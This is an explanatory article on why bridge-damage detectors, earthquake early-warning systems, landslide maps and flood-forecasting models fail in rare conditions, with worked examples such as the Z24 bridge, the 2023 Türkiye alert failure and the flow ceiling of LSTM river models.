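The best-known exception is Z24, a concrete road bridge dating from 1963 that crossed the A1 motorway between Bern and Zürich. It had a main span of 30 metres and two side spans of 14 metres. It had no known structural problems, but the authorities planned to demolish it in 1998 because a new railway needed a longer span. Researchers monitored it for about nine months from November 1997, then deliberately damaged it in stages in August and September 1998. Papers that use the data often round the whole campaign up to a year.

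*Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge* (Brincker, Andersen and Zhang, 2002) gives the bridge's natural frequencies at every stage of the test. The researchers first lowered one pier by up to 95 millimetres. Near the end, they cut tendons in three rounds. Tendons are the tensioned steel cables that hold the concrete in compression.

| Mode | Before damage (Hz) | Pier lowered 95 mm (Hz) | Change from start | Just before tendon cutting (Hz) | After the third round of cutting (Hz) |
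|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.88 | 3.69 | −4.9% | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 5.02 | 4.92 | −2.0% | 4.69 | 4.72 |
| 3 | 9.83 | 9.25 | −5.9% | 9.75 | 9.72 |
| 4 | 10.28 | 9.68 | −5.8% | 10.20 | 10.18 |
| 5 | 12.70 | 12.12 | −4.6% | 11.70 | 11.71 |
| 6 | 13.48 | 13.05 | −3.2% | 13.21 | 13.18 |

Lowering the pier produced a clear signal, but cutting the tendons changed none of the six frequencies by more than 0.7 percent, and two of them rose. Brincker and colleagues explain that vibration depends on stiffness, not strength, and a bridge can lose strength while staying almost as stiff. A detector that relies on frequencies alone could therefore miss severed tendons in any weather. The researchers recommend combining vibration data with ordinary inspection and strain measurements on vital parts such as the main tendons.

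The weather changed the bridge's frequencies more than the damage did. The air temperature ranged from −9 to 36 °C, and the usual figure for the resulting variation in each of the first four frequencies is 14 to 18 percent, with the highest frequencies in hard frost. *On the application of topological data analysis* (Gowdridge, Dervilis and Worden, 2022) gives about 30 percent for temperature and 7 percent for damage, without showing the calculations. The damage figure is close to the largest fall among the first four modes in the table above. The temperature figure is hard to reconcile with 14 to 18 percent, but with either one, the weather shifted the frequencies at least about twice as far as the damage did.

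The bridge's frequencies change slowly with temperature in warm weather but climb steeply below 0 °C. According to Soo Lon Wah and colleagues, the original study of the bridge attributed this to frozen asphalt. They list several other bridges with the same change at freezing point, including one in Meriden where frozen supports contributed.

Even the labels at Z24 are open to dispute. Impraimakis and Palkanoglou (2025), in *A generative adversarial network optimization method for damage detection and digital twinning*, trained a neural network to tell healthy measurements from damaged ones. One of their "damaged" examples is the eighth test stage, which their table lists as a reference measurement. By then the pier had settled and a foundation had tilted, so either label is defensible, but the choice affects which detections count as correct.

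### How frost hides damage and imitates it

An invented example, with numbers of roughly the right size, shows what happens to a detector trained only on warmer months. An undamaged bridge has a first natural frequency of 4.00 Hz at 0 °C. The frequency falls by 0.004 Hz for each degree above zero and rises by 0.05 Hz for each degree below. The detector has learned the trend above zero and extends it in a straight line below zero. It raises an alarm when a measurement differs from that line by more than 0.06 Hz. Damage lowers the frequency by 5 percent.

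| Bridge and weather | Measured (Hz) | Predicted (Hz) | Difference (Hz) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, 15 °C | 3.94 | 3.94 | 0.00 | No alarm, correctly |
| Damaged, 15 °C | 3.74 | 3.94 | −0.20 | Alarm, correctly |
| Sound, −5 °C | 4.25 | 4.02 | +0.23 | False alarm |
| Damaged, −5 °C | 4.04 | 4.02 | +0.02 | Missed event |

In frost, the detector raises a false alarm for the undamaged bridge and misses the damage in the damaged one, which it scores as closer to normal. An engineer who wants fewer winter alarms might set the system to respond only to falls in frequency, which would remove the false alarm but still miss the damage.

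The detector can make the opposite mistake, reporting damage in an undamaged bridge, if the owner installs the system in January and doesn't correct for temperature. The detector learns that 4.25 Hz is normal. When the weather warms to 15 °C, the undamaged bridge's frequency falls by 7 percent, more than the damage would have caused.

At the Z24 bridge, a detector trained only on readings taken above 4 °C would have had 2,089 of the 3,475 readings from the undamaged bridge that Gowdridge and colleagues used. The missing 40 percent would have included every reading taken in freezing conditions. Their method compares the overall shape of the data in different conditions, and they report that damage alters this shape more than cold does. That ranking depends on dividing each result by the number of readings, and the damage set has the fewest. Before the division, the freezing data differ more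 from the rest than the damage data do. The undamaged bridge's readings between 0 and 4 °C were also closer to the damaged bridge's readings than to its own readings in freezing conditions.

### How temperature correction works and where it stops

Engineers correct for temperature in two main ways. The first uses thermometers on the bridge. A model learns how the bridge's frequency varies with temperature while the bridge is sound, and the system then scores only the part of each measurement that temperature does not explain. Peeters and De Roeck (2001) did this in the original Z24 study, with confidence limits around the models' predictions. *Towards extraction of vibration-based damage indicators* (Limongelli, Chatzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a later version trained on 1,500 readings spread over the first eight months, including winter. Its errors stayed within the limits, apart from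 isolated outliers, until the damage began, and then showed a lasting offset. Correction can therefore work well on a real bridge if the training data cover the conditions.

The second method does not need temperature measurements. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the frequencies together vary most. Temperature is normally the largest influence, so engineers attribute that direction to temperature and look for damage in what remains. This also removes the signal of any damage that changes the frequencies in the same proportions as temperature does. Soo Lon Wah and colleagues also found that a single model cannot represent the sharp change at freezing point and may raise false alarms there. They sort the readings into groups, such as above and below zero, and analyse each group separately. On the Z24 data, this distinguished the bridge's undamaged state from its damaged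 state. However, grouping divides the training data, and the below-zero group may be small.

A model that accounts for cold weather can still raise false alarms, because cold can change the scatter of the readings as well as their average. *Removal of Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) examines KW51, a 115-metre steel railway bridge in Belgium. Nobody damaged this bridge, so the paper uses a 2019 retrofit as the change to detect. The bridge's frequencies were far more scattered in the cold, and standard corrections produced clusters of false alarms in cold spells. The paper's method lets the expected scatter vary with the conditions, which removed most of these clusters. A small one remained in late January 2019 when a random forest made the predictions and the alarm limit was lower. The method also sets wider limits in cold weather, so larger damage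 can pass unnoticed then. If the scatter doubles, so does the smallest change that the system can detect.

Estimating that scatter also takes a lot of data from the rare conditions. In *Feature Reconstruction and Monitoring of Load Test Data under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026), two of three methods gave false alarms on the Vahrendorfer Stadtweg bridge in early December, at temperatures below 5 °C. The paper suggests that sparse training data caused another cluster of false alarms. A separate spike came from a car with a trailer and a wheel loader crossing the bridge to move the test weights, not from temperature.

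*Tracking the normal modes of an overpass highway bridge* (2025) reports that one mode disappeared entirely with the seasons, which the paper attributes to thermal expansion of the deck. A correction formula cannot be applied to a missing mode, and software that simply takes the next peak in its place would compare two different modes. Zuerbes and co-authors, who analysed four years of data from a bridge built in Luxembourg in 2006, list temperature, the force of the vibration and the normal ageing of concrete among the influences that engineers must remove. A single year of training data can cover the seasons, but not the slow ageing that comes later.

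### Why a detector does not transfer to another bridge

If one bridge has no records of damage, an obvious remedy is to borrow a detector from a bridge that has them. The difficulty is that bridges differ from each other by more than a damaged bridge differs from its former self. For a simple beam of span L, the first natural frequency is

f = (π/2L²)√(EI/m),

where EI is the bending stiffness and m the mass per metre. A span 3 percent longer lowers the frequency by 5.7 percent, slightly more than lowering the pier at Z24 by 95 millimetres did. A detector carried over unchanged would treat this harmless difference as damage. The response to weather differs too, because it depends on the asphalt, the supports and the material of the deck.

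Methods that try to reduce this mismatch are usually called domain adaptation. They transform the data from both structures until the two sets are statistically similar, either by reducing a measured distance between them or by training a network until a second network cannot classify readings by structure. A detector trained on one set should then work on the other, without any examples of damage from the second bridge.

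Zhang and Liang reviewed 68 studies of such methods in vibration monitoring, published up to October 2025. They conclude that adaptation has improved generalisation significantly, but call the move from controlled settings to real infrastructure "a formidable challenge". The test structures in their tables include monitored highway and railway bridges, but also many scale models, laboratory frames and computer simulations. Success on a laboratory frame is weak evidence that a method will work on a bridge in winter, because the frame is not exposed to winter conditions. The studies are also hard to compare because they use different datasets, measures of success and test procedures. Many do not quantify the uncertainty of their results, which an engineer would need to decide whether to close a bridge.

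Adaptation also carries a risk that an average score would not show. Zhang and Liang point out that many existing bridges have no measurements from when they were sound. If the second bridge is already damaged when monitoring begins, the method aligns its readings with those of a healthy bridge, and the detector treats the existing damage as normal.

### Cracks in photographs

Small local cracks are hard to detect from vibration, so inspectors also photograph bridges, often from drones, and use image models to mark the cracks. These models learn from examples of damage, since cracked concrete is easy to find. For these models, unfamiliar conditions are surfaces, lighting and camera distances that are missing from the training photographs.

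In most training photographs a crack is a thin, dark, irregular line on pale concrete, and a model can score well by finding such lines. The shadow of a cable or branch and the edge of a water stain look the same. Shadows and stains can also hide a real crack by darkening the concrete around it until the contrast disappears, and pale mineral deposits can fill a crack so that it shows as a light line. A model trained on concrete has had no examples of the mortar joints in brickwork, the grain in timber or the scratches on painted steel. If the camera is far enough away that each pixel covers a millimetre of the surface, a crack 0.2 millimetres wide changes the brightness of a pixel only slightly.

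Developers can measure this weakness by training a model on one collection of photographs and testing it on another, which is similar to holding out whole combinations of steel channels in the previous section. The choice of score matters because cracks occupy a small part of a bridge. Suppose inspectors divide their photographs into 10,000 squares, of which 50 contain a crack. The results below are invented.

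| | Photographs like the training data | A stained bridge in low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks found | 48 | 35 |
| Cracks missed | 2 | 15 |
| False alarms | 199 | 995 |
| Squares classified correctly | 98.0% | 89.9% |

Overall accuracy falls by 8 percentage points, but the number of missed cracks rises more than sevenfold. A model that never reported a crack would be 99.5 percent accurate, which is higher than both results. To be useful, a cross-dataset test therefore has to count missed cracks and false alarms separately. Human inspectors also miss cracks, so a fair comparison tests the model against inspectors on the same surfaces.

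The false alarms are a safety problem as well as a nuisance. On the stained bridge, an inspector would have to check 1,030 marked squares to find 35 cracks, and might stop looking carefully long before the end. Those squares would not include the 15 cracks the model missed.

### Faulty sensors

A monitoring system gets all its information about a bridge from sensors, which wear out sooner than the bridge does. Limongelli and colleagues report that even in the carefully run Z24 project, some accelerometers drifted considerably and a few failed.

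Whether a sensor fault looks like damage depends on what the monitoring system calculates. If one accelerometer loses 10 percent of its sensitivity, the peaks in its record become lower but stay at the same frequencies. A score based on frequency hardly changes, but one based on mode shapes does, because the deck seems to move less at that point. Limongelli and colleagues located the lowered pier by fitting a smooth curve to each mode shape and finding where the measured shape departed from it. One weak sensor could produce a similar local departure on an undamaged bridge. Brincker and colleagues recommend using mode shapes when no temperature correction is available, because temperature affects them less than it affects frequencies. This reduces the risk of errors from frost but increases the risk from faulty accelerometers.

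A fault can also hide damage. In the invented example above, suppose the engineer has since added winter data, so the detector correctly predicts 4.25 Hz at −5 °C. The damaged bridge, at 4.04 Hz, now sets off the alarm. But if the thermometer sticks at +2 °C, the detector predicts 3.99 Hz, the difference shrinks to 0.05 Hz, and the alarm stays off. This failure is silent because every accelerometer is working and the thermometer reading is plausible.

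Gaps in the record are easier to notice, but filling them can hide damage. Yang and colleagues list sensor failure, interrupted communication and interference as causes of missing data. Developers now fill such gaps with generative models, which produce artificial data resembling their training data. A model trained on data from the bridge when it was sound will therefore generate readings typical of that condition. If the failed sensor was the one nearest the damage, these readings will falsely indicate that the bridge is still sound.

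Missing readings can also weaken a detector before it enters service. Researchers monitored the KW51 bridge for more than seven months before its retrofit, but gaps in the temperature and humidity records left only four months of usable training data.

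## Earthquake and landslide warnings in rare events

An earthquake warning system has a few seconds to act, whereas an engineer who doubts a bridge's damage score can recheck the score the next day. The system's worst errors tend to come in the largest earthquakes, which are rare in the data and still growing when the system estimates their size.

### Estimating magnitude from the first seconds

When a fault slips, it sends out two main kinds of wave. P waves travel at roughly 6 kilometres a second and do little damage, while S waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second and cause most of the damage. A warning travels through the phone network almost instantly, so it can overtake the S waves. If a system detects an earthquake 5 seconds after it starts, a city 100 kilometres away has about 23 seconds before the S waves arrive, and a town 20 kilometres away has less than one second.

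*The Transformer Earthquake Alerting Model* (Münchmeyer, Bindi and colleagues, 2021) divides established earthquake warning methods into two classes. Propagation-based methods warn a place once sensors near it record strong shaking. They are more accurate but leave little time to act. Source-based methods give more warning time.

1. Several sensors detect the P wave, and the differences in arrival time give the location.
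2. The system measures how far the ground moved in the first seconds of the P wave.
3. A formula converts that movement into a magnitude, usually in the form M = a log D + b log R + c, where D is the peak movement, R is the distance to the source, and a, b and c come from past earthquakes.
4. Another formula predicts the shaking at each place from the magnitude and distance, and the system alerts the places where it exceeds a set level.

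The third step, estimating the magnitude, is the least certain, and its errors carry into the fourth, because a magnitude that is too low gives an alert area that is too small. *Towards Global Earthquake Early Warning with the MyShake Smartphone Seismic Network* (2019) points out that earthquakes of different magnitudes produce overlapping peak motions at the same distance, especially in the P wave. Because of this overlap, no model can reliably recover the magnitude from one early measurement of acceleration.

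Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of seismic moment, which is the area of fault that slipped multiplied by the average slip and the stiffness of the rock. An increase of one unit in magnitude multiplies the moment by about 32, and an increase of 0.2 units about doubles it.

Slip usually spreads along a fault at two or three kilometres a second, so a rupture several hundred kilometres long can last a minute or more. *A probabilistic view on rupture predictability* (2022) tested whether the early part of a rupture reveals its final size, and found that the final magnitude can be assessed only after the rate of moment release has peaked. When a rupture has released as much moment as a complete magnitude 6.5 earthquake, the forecasts are nearly identical whether it will end at 7.0 or 8.0. A system that issues an alert five seconds into a large earthquake is therefore estimating the final magnitude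 before most of the moment has been released.

Large earthquakes are also scarce in any record. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, so a catalogue with 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more would contain about ten of magnitude 7 or more and one of magnitude 8 or more.

### The 2023 Türkiye earthquakes

Google runs Android Earthquake Alerts, a warning system, in nearly 100 countries, many of which have no other. It uses the accelerometers in Android phones, the sensors that detect when a phone is tilted so that the screen can rotate. A phone that is lying still reports any sudden shaking to Google's servers, which check whether an earthquake would explain the reports from many phones at once. The system sends alerts for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025, *Global earthquake detection and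 warning using Android phones*).

Alerts have two levels. "Be Aware" is for weak shaking and appears as an ordinary notification, which Do Not Disturb silences. "Take Action" is for stronger shaking. It fills the screen, sounds a loud alarm and overrides Do Not Disturb.

At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Türkiye, and another very large one followed later that day. More than 55,000 people died. The warning system detected the first earthquake but estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. A magnitude of 4.5 would barely have qualified for an alert. The earthquake's actual seismic moment was between 22,000 and 89,000 times what those estimates imply.

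The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that about 10 million people within 98 miles (158 kilometres) of the first earthquake's epicentre could have received Google's top-level alert, with up to 35 seconds of warning. Google sent only 469 of these alerts. Another half a million people got the weaker alert, but most people were asleep, and only the top-level alert would have woken them. The system also underestimated the second earthquake, sending 8,158 top-level alerts and just under four million weaker ones.

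For almost everyone in the danger zone, this was a missed event. It was also a silent failure, because a magnitude of 4.9 is an ordinary result and nothing marked it as doubtful. Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had "performed well", although the BBC's reporters spent months in the affected towns and found nobody who had received a top-level alert before the first earthquake. Google's researchers did not publish the details of the failure until more than two years after the event.

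The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* lists the three causes that Google gave.

- The system analysed too short a stretch of shaking and missed the earthquake's full strength.
- Too many phones sent unreliable data because people were moving or dropping them.
- The weaker alerts made phones vibrate, and the system picked up those vibrations as well.

The first cause is expected for a rupture that was still growing. The third is a common-cause failure, because the system used the same phones as sensors and alarms, and its first alerts degraded the data for its later estimates. Such a fault is hard to find in small earthquakes because they set off few alerts.

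Google's researchers changed the algorithm and simulated the first earthquake again. The new version generated 10 million top-level alerts and 67 million weaker ones, which suggests that the main obstacle was the algorithm, not the phones. The result is weak evidence of how the system will perform in the next large earthquake, because the engineers already knew the right answer when they made the changes. A learned model's score on its own training data is weak evidence for the same reason.

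A different network provides better evidence that phones can detect such an earthquake. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* reports that the Earthquake Network app, which people have to install themselves, gave some users up to 58 seconds of warning before strong shaking in the same magnitude 7.8 earthquake.

### Whether the estimator was learned

Google has not clearly said whether machine learning estimated the magnitude in 2023. According to the *Science* paper, phones look for a sudden increase in acceleration, and the servers estimate magnitude from the arrival time and amplitude of the P and S waves. That description fits a conventional formula like the one given above, but a learned model could use the same inputs. The Decoder states, without citing a source, that the system relies on classic signal-processing rules and that Google is now adding AI forecasting models.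 Stogaitis (2025), in *Android Earthquake Alerts*, writes that the system is "constantly learning and improving", which could simply mean that engineers adjust it after each earthquake.

The estimator was therefore probably hand-built. The Türkiye failure shows how any estimator can fail when engineers have tuned it mostly on small and moderate earthquakes, but not how often learned models fail.

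### Google's later accuracy figures

Stogaitis reports that the median absolute error of the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. Half the first estimates are now within 0.25 of the true magnitude, an improvement for ordinary earthquakes.

The median error barely reflects how the system performs in the largest earthquakes. Google has issued alerts for a little over 2,000 earthquakes. If these followed the rule of thumb above, about two would be magnitude 7.5 or more. The system could underestimate both by three units, as it did in Türkiye, and the median would hardly change. Absolute error also gives overestimates and underestimates equal weight, even though an underestimate in a large earthquake leaves people without a warning. It would be more useful to list the error for each earthquake above magnitude 7, along with the share of people in the strong-shaking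 zone who got the top-level alert in time.

Google has since published that kind of detail for one earthquake, a magnitude 6.2 that struck under the Sea of Marmara, 75 kilometres from Istanbul, on 23 April 2025. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, gives the sequence of estimates.

| Seconds after the earthquake began | Estimated magnitude | Alerts |
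|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 4.83 | First "Be Aware" alert |
| About 9 | 5.03 | First "Take Action" alert |
| 12.7 | 5.82 | Larger areas for both levels |
| 17.1 | 6.04 | Last update |

The paper's main result is that the system achieved 90 percent true positives and 99 percent precision for the weaker alert. This means that about 36 million people, or 90 percent of those in the area of at least weak shaking, could have received that alert before the shaking arrived if they had a working Android phone.

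The top-level alert did far worse. It is meant for people who will experience at least moderate shaking (level V on the Modified Mercalli scale of local intensity). About 8 million people experienced such shaking, but only about 1 percent of them, or 117,000, could have received the alert, and it would have reached them 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking did. Mousavi and colleagues attribute this to the final estimate, which was 0.16 too low and made the alert area too small. That error was well below the median of 0.25, but it was apparently enough to make the alert miss nearly everyone it was meant for. The slow rise of the estimate must have contributed too, because even people inside the alert area would have received the alert late.

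Most of the 8 million people had already received the weaker alert, and many would have noticed the alert because the earthquake struck at lunchtime. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that those notifications would mostly not have woken people at night. They also warn against generalising from this earthquake, whose magnitude of 6.2 they call a "sweet spot", large enough to trigger widespread alerts but small enough to avoid the problems of estimating magnitudes above 7.

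The user surveys show the same pattern as the calculated warning times. Of 67,056 people who answered a question in the alert, 50.5 percent said the alert came before the shaking. Within 50 kilometres of the epicentre, most said it came during or after. However, the respondents chose to take part, and people remember the order of events poorly in an earthquake.

The system also sent no alert for an aftershock about two minutes later, which it estimated at magnitude 4.13. Other agencies' estimates ranged from 4.7 to 5.9, so the true magnitude is uncertain. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that waves from the main earthquake were still obscuring the start of the aftershock. They add that people may have been handling their phones after the first alert, a problem similar to the one Google found in the Türkiye data.

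Google's alert system faced a harder test on 24 June 2026, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela in quick succession. El Español's *Así ha alertado Google de los fuertes terremotos de Venezuela* (2026) describes a screenshot of a top-level alert that estimated the magnitude at 7.0, and The Week's *Can Google predict earthquakes?* (2026) describes others that estimated it at 6.2. The screenshots do not establish which estimate came first or which earthquake each refers to. Both estimates are much closer to the actual magnitudes than the estimates in Türkiye were.

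In Harvard EPS's interview *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), Mousavi cites hundreds of videos and thousands of comments as some of the most robust evidence that the system worked as expected. In some videos the shaking starts 20 or 30 seconds after the alert, which is good evidence that some people got a useful warning. The videos cannot show what share of the people in danger got one, because they leave out people who never received an alert.

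### Learned magnitude models on large earthquakes

Researchers have tested machine-learning models on recordings of past earthquakes, not in public service. Zhang, Zhang and Tian (2020), in *Real-time Earthquake Early Warning with Deep Learning*, trained a neural network on about 2,500 earthquakes in central Italy. They tested it on the magnitude 6.0 earthquake of 24 August 2016 and the 500 aftershocks that followed. The network estimated the main earthquake's magnitude at 4.8 after four seconds of P waves, 5.1 after nine seconds and 5.6 after fifteen.

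Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that the system determines magnitudes reliably from four seconds on, with a mean error of 0.31. That average comes mostly from small aftershocks. For the earthquake in the test that did most of the damage, the error at four seconds was 1.2 units, or a factor of about 60 in seismic moment. The researchers attribute this error to clipping, which happens when the ground moves further than a sensor can record, and expect sensors built for strong motion to solve the problem. Small earthquakes do not cause clipping, so it is also a problem of rare inputs.

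The test was also easier than real use would be, because the training data included recordings that did not yet exist on the morning of 24 August 2016. The data covered February 2016 to September 2018, except for the test week, and so contained later earthquakes from the same sequence, up to magnitude 6.5.

Even with perfect sensors, a learned model tends to underestimate large earthquakes, for a statistical reason. Suppose the first four seconds of a recording fit the start of a magnitude 6 earthquake and the start of a magnitude 7.5 equally well. By the rule of thumb, the training data contain about 32 times as many magnitude 6 earthquakes. A well-trained model will then give magnitude 7.5 a probability of 3 percent, and its average estimate will be 6.05. That is the best estimate across all such recordings, but it is far too low when the earthquake is the larger one.

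Developers can respond by repeating the large earthquakes in the training data. If each magnitude 7.5 earthquake appears ten times as often, the model's probability for that magnitude rises to 24 percent and its average estimate rises to 6.36, but it will also overestimate more of the magnitude 6 earthquakes.

Operators can instead leave the probabilities unchanged and issue warnings even when they are low. If a missed major earthquake does fifty times as much harm as a false alarm, a warning is worthwhile at any probability above about 2 percent, so the 3 percent in the example is enough. The model must output probabilities, not only a single number, and they must be accurate for rare events, where accuracy is hardest to check.

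Münchmeyer and colleagues built TEAM, a neural network that uses both remedies. It takes raw recordings from any set of stations and outputs probabilities for the peak shaking at any chosen place, without estimating a magnitude. The operator chooses a level of shaking and a probability threshold, and the system warns every place where the predicted probability of exceeding that level is above the threshold. For shaking of 10 percent of gravity, lowering the threshold from 50 to 20 percent lengthened the average warning by 2.3 seconds in Japan and 1.2 seconds in Italy, but caused more false alarms.

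A related model, TEAM-LM, estimates an earthquake's magnitude and location. In *Earthquake magnitude and location estimation from real time seismic waveforms* (2021), Münchmeyer, Bindi and colleagues trained and tested it on three collections of seismic recordings.

| Region | Years | Earthquakes | Magnitudes, 5th percentile to maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Chile | 2007–2014 | 96,133 | 1.21–8.27 |
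| Italy | 2008–2019 | 7,055 | 2.7–6.5 |
| Japan | 1997–2018 | 13,512 | 2.7–9.0 |

For Chile and Japan, the model was trained on the earlier years and tested on the later ones, as a real system would have to be. For Italy, the whole of 2016 was held out for testing. The largest earthquake that year was magnitude 6.5, compared with 6.1 for the largest in the training data. Overall, the model was considerably more accurate than a conventional magnitude algorithm, and training on four times as much data cut its average errors by more than half. But the basic version systematically underestimated large earthquakes. Adding earthquakes from other regions to the training data reduced this bias and in some cases removed it.

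The researchers first trained TEAM, the shaking model, on Japanese and Italian recordings together. They then continued training it on Italian recordings and those of a few large, shallow Japanese earthquakes under land, the type that Italy can expect. For strong shaking, the added Japanese data raised the F1 score by more than 20 points out of 100. This score combines the share of alerts that were correct with the share of strongly shaken places that received an alert. The method works because the duration of a large earthquake and the extent of its shaking depend mostly on its size, not on the country. However, the model became somewhat overconfident for the strongest shaking in Italy, and the researchers suspect that the added Japanese data caused this.

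An increase from magnitude 6.1 to 6.5 is only about a fourfold increase in seismic moment. To test a much larger step, the researchers retrained TEAM without data from 2011, the year of the magnitude 9.1 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, and tested it on that year. Twenty seconds after the first P wave, TEAM still considerably underestimated the strength and extent of the Tohoku shaking. The two conventional methods in the comparison also underestimated both, and the source-based method was the furthest off. The propagation-based method gave the most correct warnings because it responds to shaking that has already arrived and does not depend on predicting the earthquake's final size. However, its warnings came at short notice and included some false alarms.

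Data from other regions could not fix the failure at Tohoku, since hardly any recordings of comparable earthquakes exist worldwide. More data might not have been enough either, because the main slip did not begin until about 20 seconds after the earthquake started, and TEAM used at most 25 seconds of recording. The researchers suggest using longer recordings and simulated earthquakes, though any errors in the simulations would carry over into the model. Operators can also run several warning algorithms with different weaknesses side by side.

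TEAM-LM's accuracy also depended on the region. It located earthquakes very precisely in areas with plenty of training data, but far less well elsewhere, with some enormous errors. Münchmeyer and colleagues attribute these failures to learning from data without any physical constraints. They expect most deep-learning models for rapid earthquake assessment published up to then to fail in the same way.

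### Landslide maps and landslide warnings

Location matters even more for landslides, because slopes a few kilometres apart can have different rock, soil and drainage. Machine-learning models for landslides either map susceptibility or support warnings. A susceptibility map scores each patch of ground for how prone it is to slide, based on properties that change slowly, such as steepness, rock type and plant cover. Planners use it to decide where people may build. A warning model also uses rainfall, snowmelt and soil wetness to estimate whether slopes will fail in the next hours or days.

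The landslide map shows where slopes may fail but not when, so a good map score is not evidence that warnings will be timely. A map error can also cause a missed warning if the operator issues warnings only for slopes marked as dangerous. A slope wrongly marked as safe would then never get a warning, even in heavy rain.

Developers usually build a landslide map by dividing the land into small squares and training a model on squares where past slides did and did not occur. If they pick the test squares at random, near-copies of those squares in the training data inflate the score, as they did for the steel channels. Suppose an old landslide covers 50 squares and the developer trains on a random 70 percent of all the squares in the valley. For each test square from that slide, the training data will contain about 34 others from the same slide, with almost the same steepness, rock and height.

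What the developer withholds determines what the score measures.

| Withheld for the test | What a good score shows |
|---|---|
| Random squares | The model can fill gaps within slides that surveyors have already mapped |
| Whole landslides | It can find other slides in the same valley |
| Whole valleys or regions | It can work where nobody has mapped the slides |
| Whole storms or later years | It can anticipate slides that have not happened yet |

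Withholding whole regions from training can be too strict a test for a map that will serve only one district, because it removes local data that the model would have in use.

The choice of stable squares can also inflate the score. A common measure is the probability that the model rates a random landslide square as more hazardous than a random stable one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect map scores 1. If half of the stable squares lie on flat valley floors, where the ground does not slide, a model that rates flat ground lowest and guesses everywhere else scores 0.75. It would not help a planner choose between two hillsides. Comparing slides only with stable ground of similar steepness removes this advantage.

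### Reading detection and false-alarm rates

Developers of warning models often report a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. The detection rate is normally the share of real events that got a warning. "False-alarm rate" can mean the share of quiet days on which the system raised an alarm or the share of alarms that were false. These two rates are very different when events are rare.

A hypothetical district has 20 landslide days in ten years. Its warning system correctly warns of 15 of them (75 percent) and misses five. The system's developer reports 10 percent false alarms.

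| Meaning of "10 percent false alarms" | False alarms in ten years | Share of all alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of the 3,630 quiet days | 363 | 96% |
| 10 percent of the alarms | About 2 | 10% |

In the first case the village evacuates unnecessarily about three times a month and will soon stop responding. In the second the system is very good. The detection rate also depends on what the developer counts as an event. If one storm sets off 200 slides and each slide counts as an event, a single correct warning can largely determine the rate. Splitting those slides at random between training and test data makes the rate even less reliable, because the model is then tested on a storm it was trained on.

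Neither rate shows how well the system works in the storms that cause the most deaths. Suppose 18 of the 20 landslide days followed ordinary storms and two followed extreme ones. A system that caught 15 of the ordinary days and neither of the extreme ones would still have a detection rate of 75 percent. Even if it caught both extreme days, the formula for failure-free tests gives a 95 percent confidence limit of 78 percent on the share of such storms it could miss. Developers can at least report the extreme events in the test set separately and state how the heaviest rain in the test compares with the heaviest in the training data. If the test contains no heavier rain than the training data, the score doesn't measure how the system performs in record rainfall.

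## Forecasts of record-breaking weather and floods

Landslide and flood warnings that look more than a few hours ahead use forecasts of rain and temperature, so record rainfall can cause errors in the weather forecast as well as in the warning model. *Machine Learning for Postprocessing Ensemble Streamflow Forecasts* (2021) describes a system in which a weather model predicts the rain, a physical model of the river basin converts it into river flow, and a learned model corrects the flow. If the weather model underestimates a record storm, the river model receives an ordinary storm as its input and can add its own error.

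### The highest flow that a river model can predict

The learned model in that chain is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which *Fine Flood Forecasts* (2025) calls the state of the art among learned models of river flow. The paper's LSTM takes 365 days of weather and hydrological data and outputs a single flow value. It works through the days in order and keeps a running memory, which can represent slow processes such as water collecting in the ground.

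The memory consists of many units, each with a cell state c that the network updates at every step. A unit passes on only a compressed version of its cell state, called the hidden value:

h = o × tanh(c),

where the output gate o lies between 0 and 1, and tanh is an S-shaped function that lies between −1 and 1. However large c becomes, h stays between −1 and 1. A common design then uses a linear layer to convert the hidden values into a flow:

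flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Training fixes b and the weights w. The predicted flow is highest when every hidden value is at its limit and has the same sign as its weight. The largest possible prediction is therefore b plus the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Suppose a small network has three units, with b = 100 and weights of 300, 200 and −100, all in cubic metres per second. Its ceiling is 100 + 300 + 200 + 100 = 700. During the largest flood in the training data, the output gates are fully open and the cell states are 1.1, 0.87 and −0.55.

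| Cell states | Hidden values | Predicted flow (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
| As in the largest training flood | 0.80, 0.70, −0.50 | 530 |
| Twice as large | 0.98, 0.94, −0.80 | 661 |
| Four times as large | 1.00, 1.00, −0.98 | 697 |
| Any size | At most 1 in size | Below 700 |

The first doubling adds about 130 cubic metres per second and the second adds only 36. If a storm raises the river's flow to 900 cubic metres per second, the model cannot predict it, and nothing in its output of 697 indicates the error. A ReLU network has the opposite problem because its output can continue in a straight line indefinitely. Predicting the logarithm of the flow can raise an LSTM's ceiling but does not remove it. The developer can at least calculate the ceiling before the model is used and compare it with the largest plausible flood.

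The ceiling may not prevent an alert. *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (2021) describes a system that sends an alert when the highest forecast river level exceeds a threshold set for that gauge, then uses the same forecast to map the land that will flood. If the threshold in the example corresponds to 400 cubic metres per second, the system correctly sends the alert but maps the flood for 697 cubic metres per second instead of 900. People living between the mapped and actual flood lines would get no warning, so this is a missed event for them.

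*Community HydroAgent* (2026) cites a stress test by Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2025), who withheld from training every year with a flow above the five-year level, which a river exceeds about once in five years on average. Both standalone models and hybrids, which combine a learned model with hydrological equations, underestimated the largest flows. The LSTM's ceiling is probably not the only cause, because a hybrid whose equations produce the final flow need not have that ceiling. Training that minimises average error also pulls predictions towards ordinary floods.

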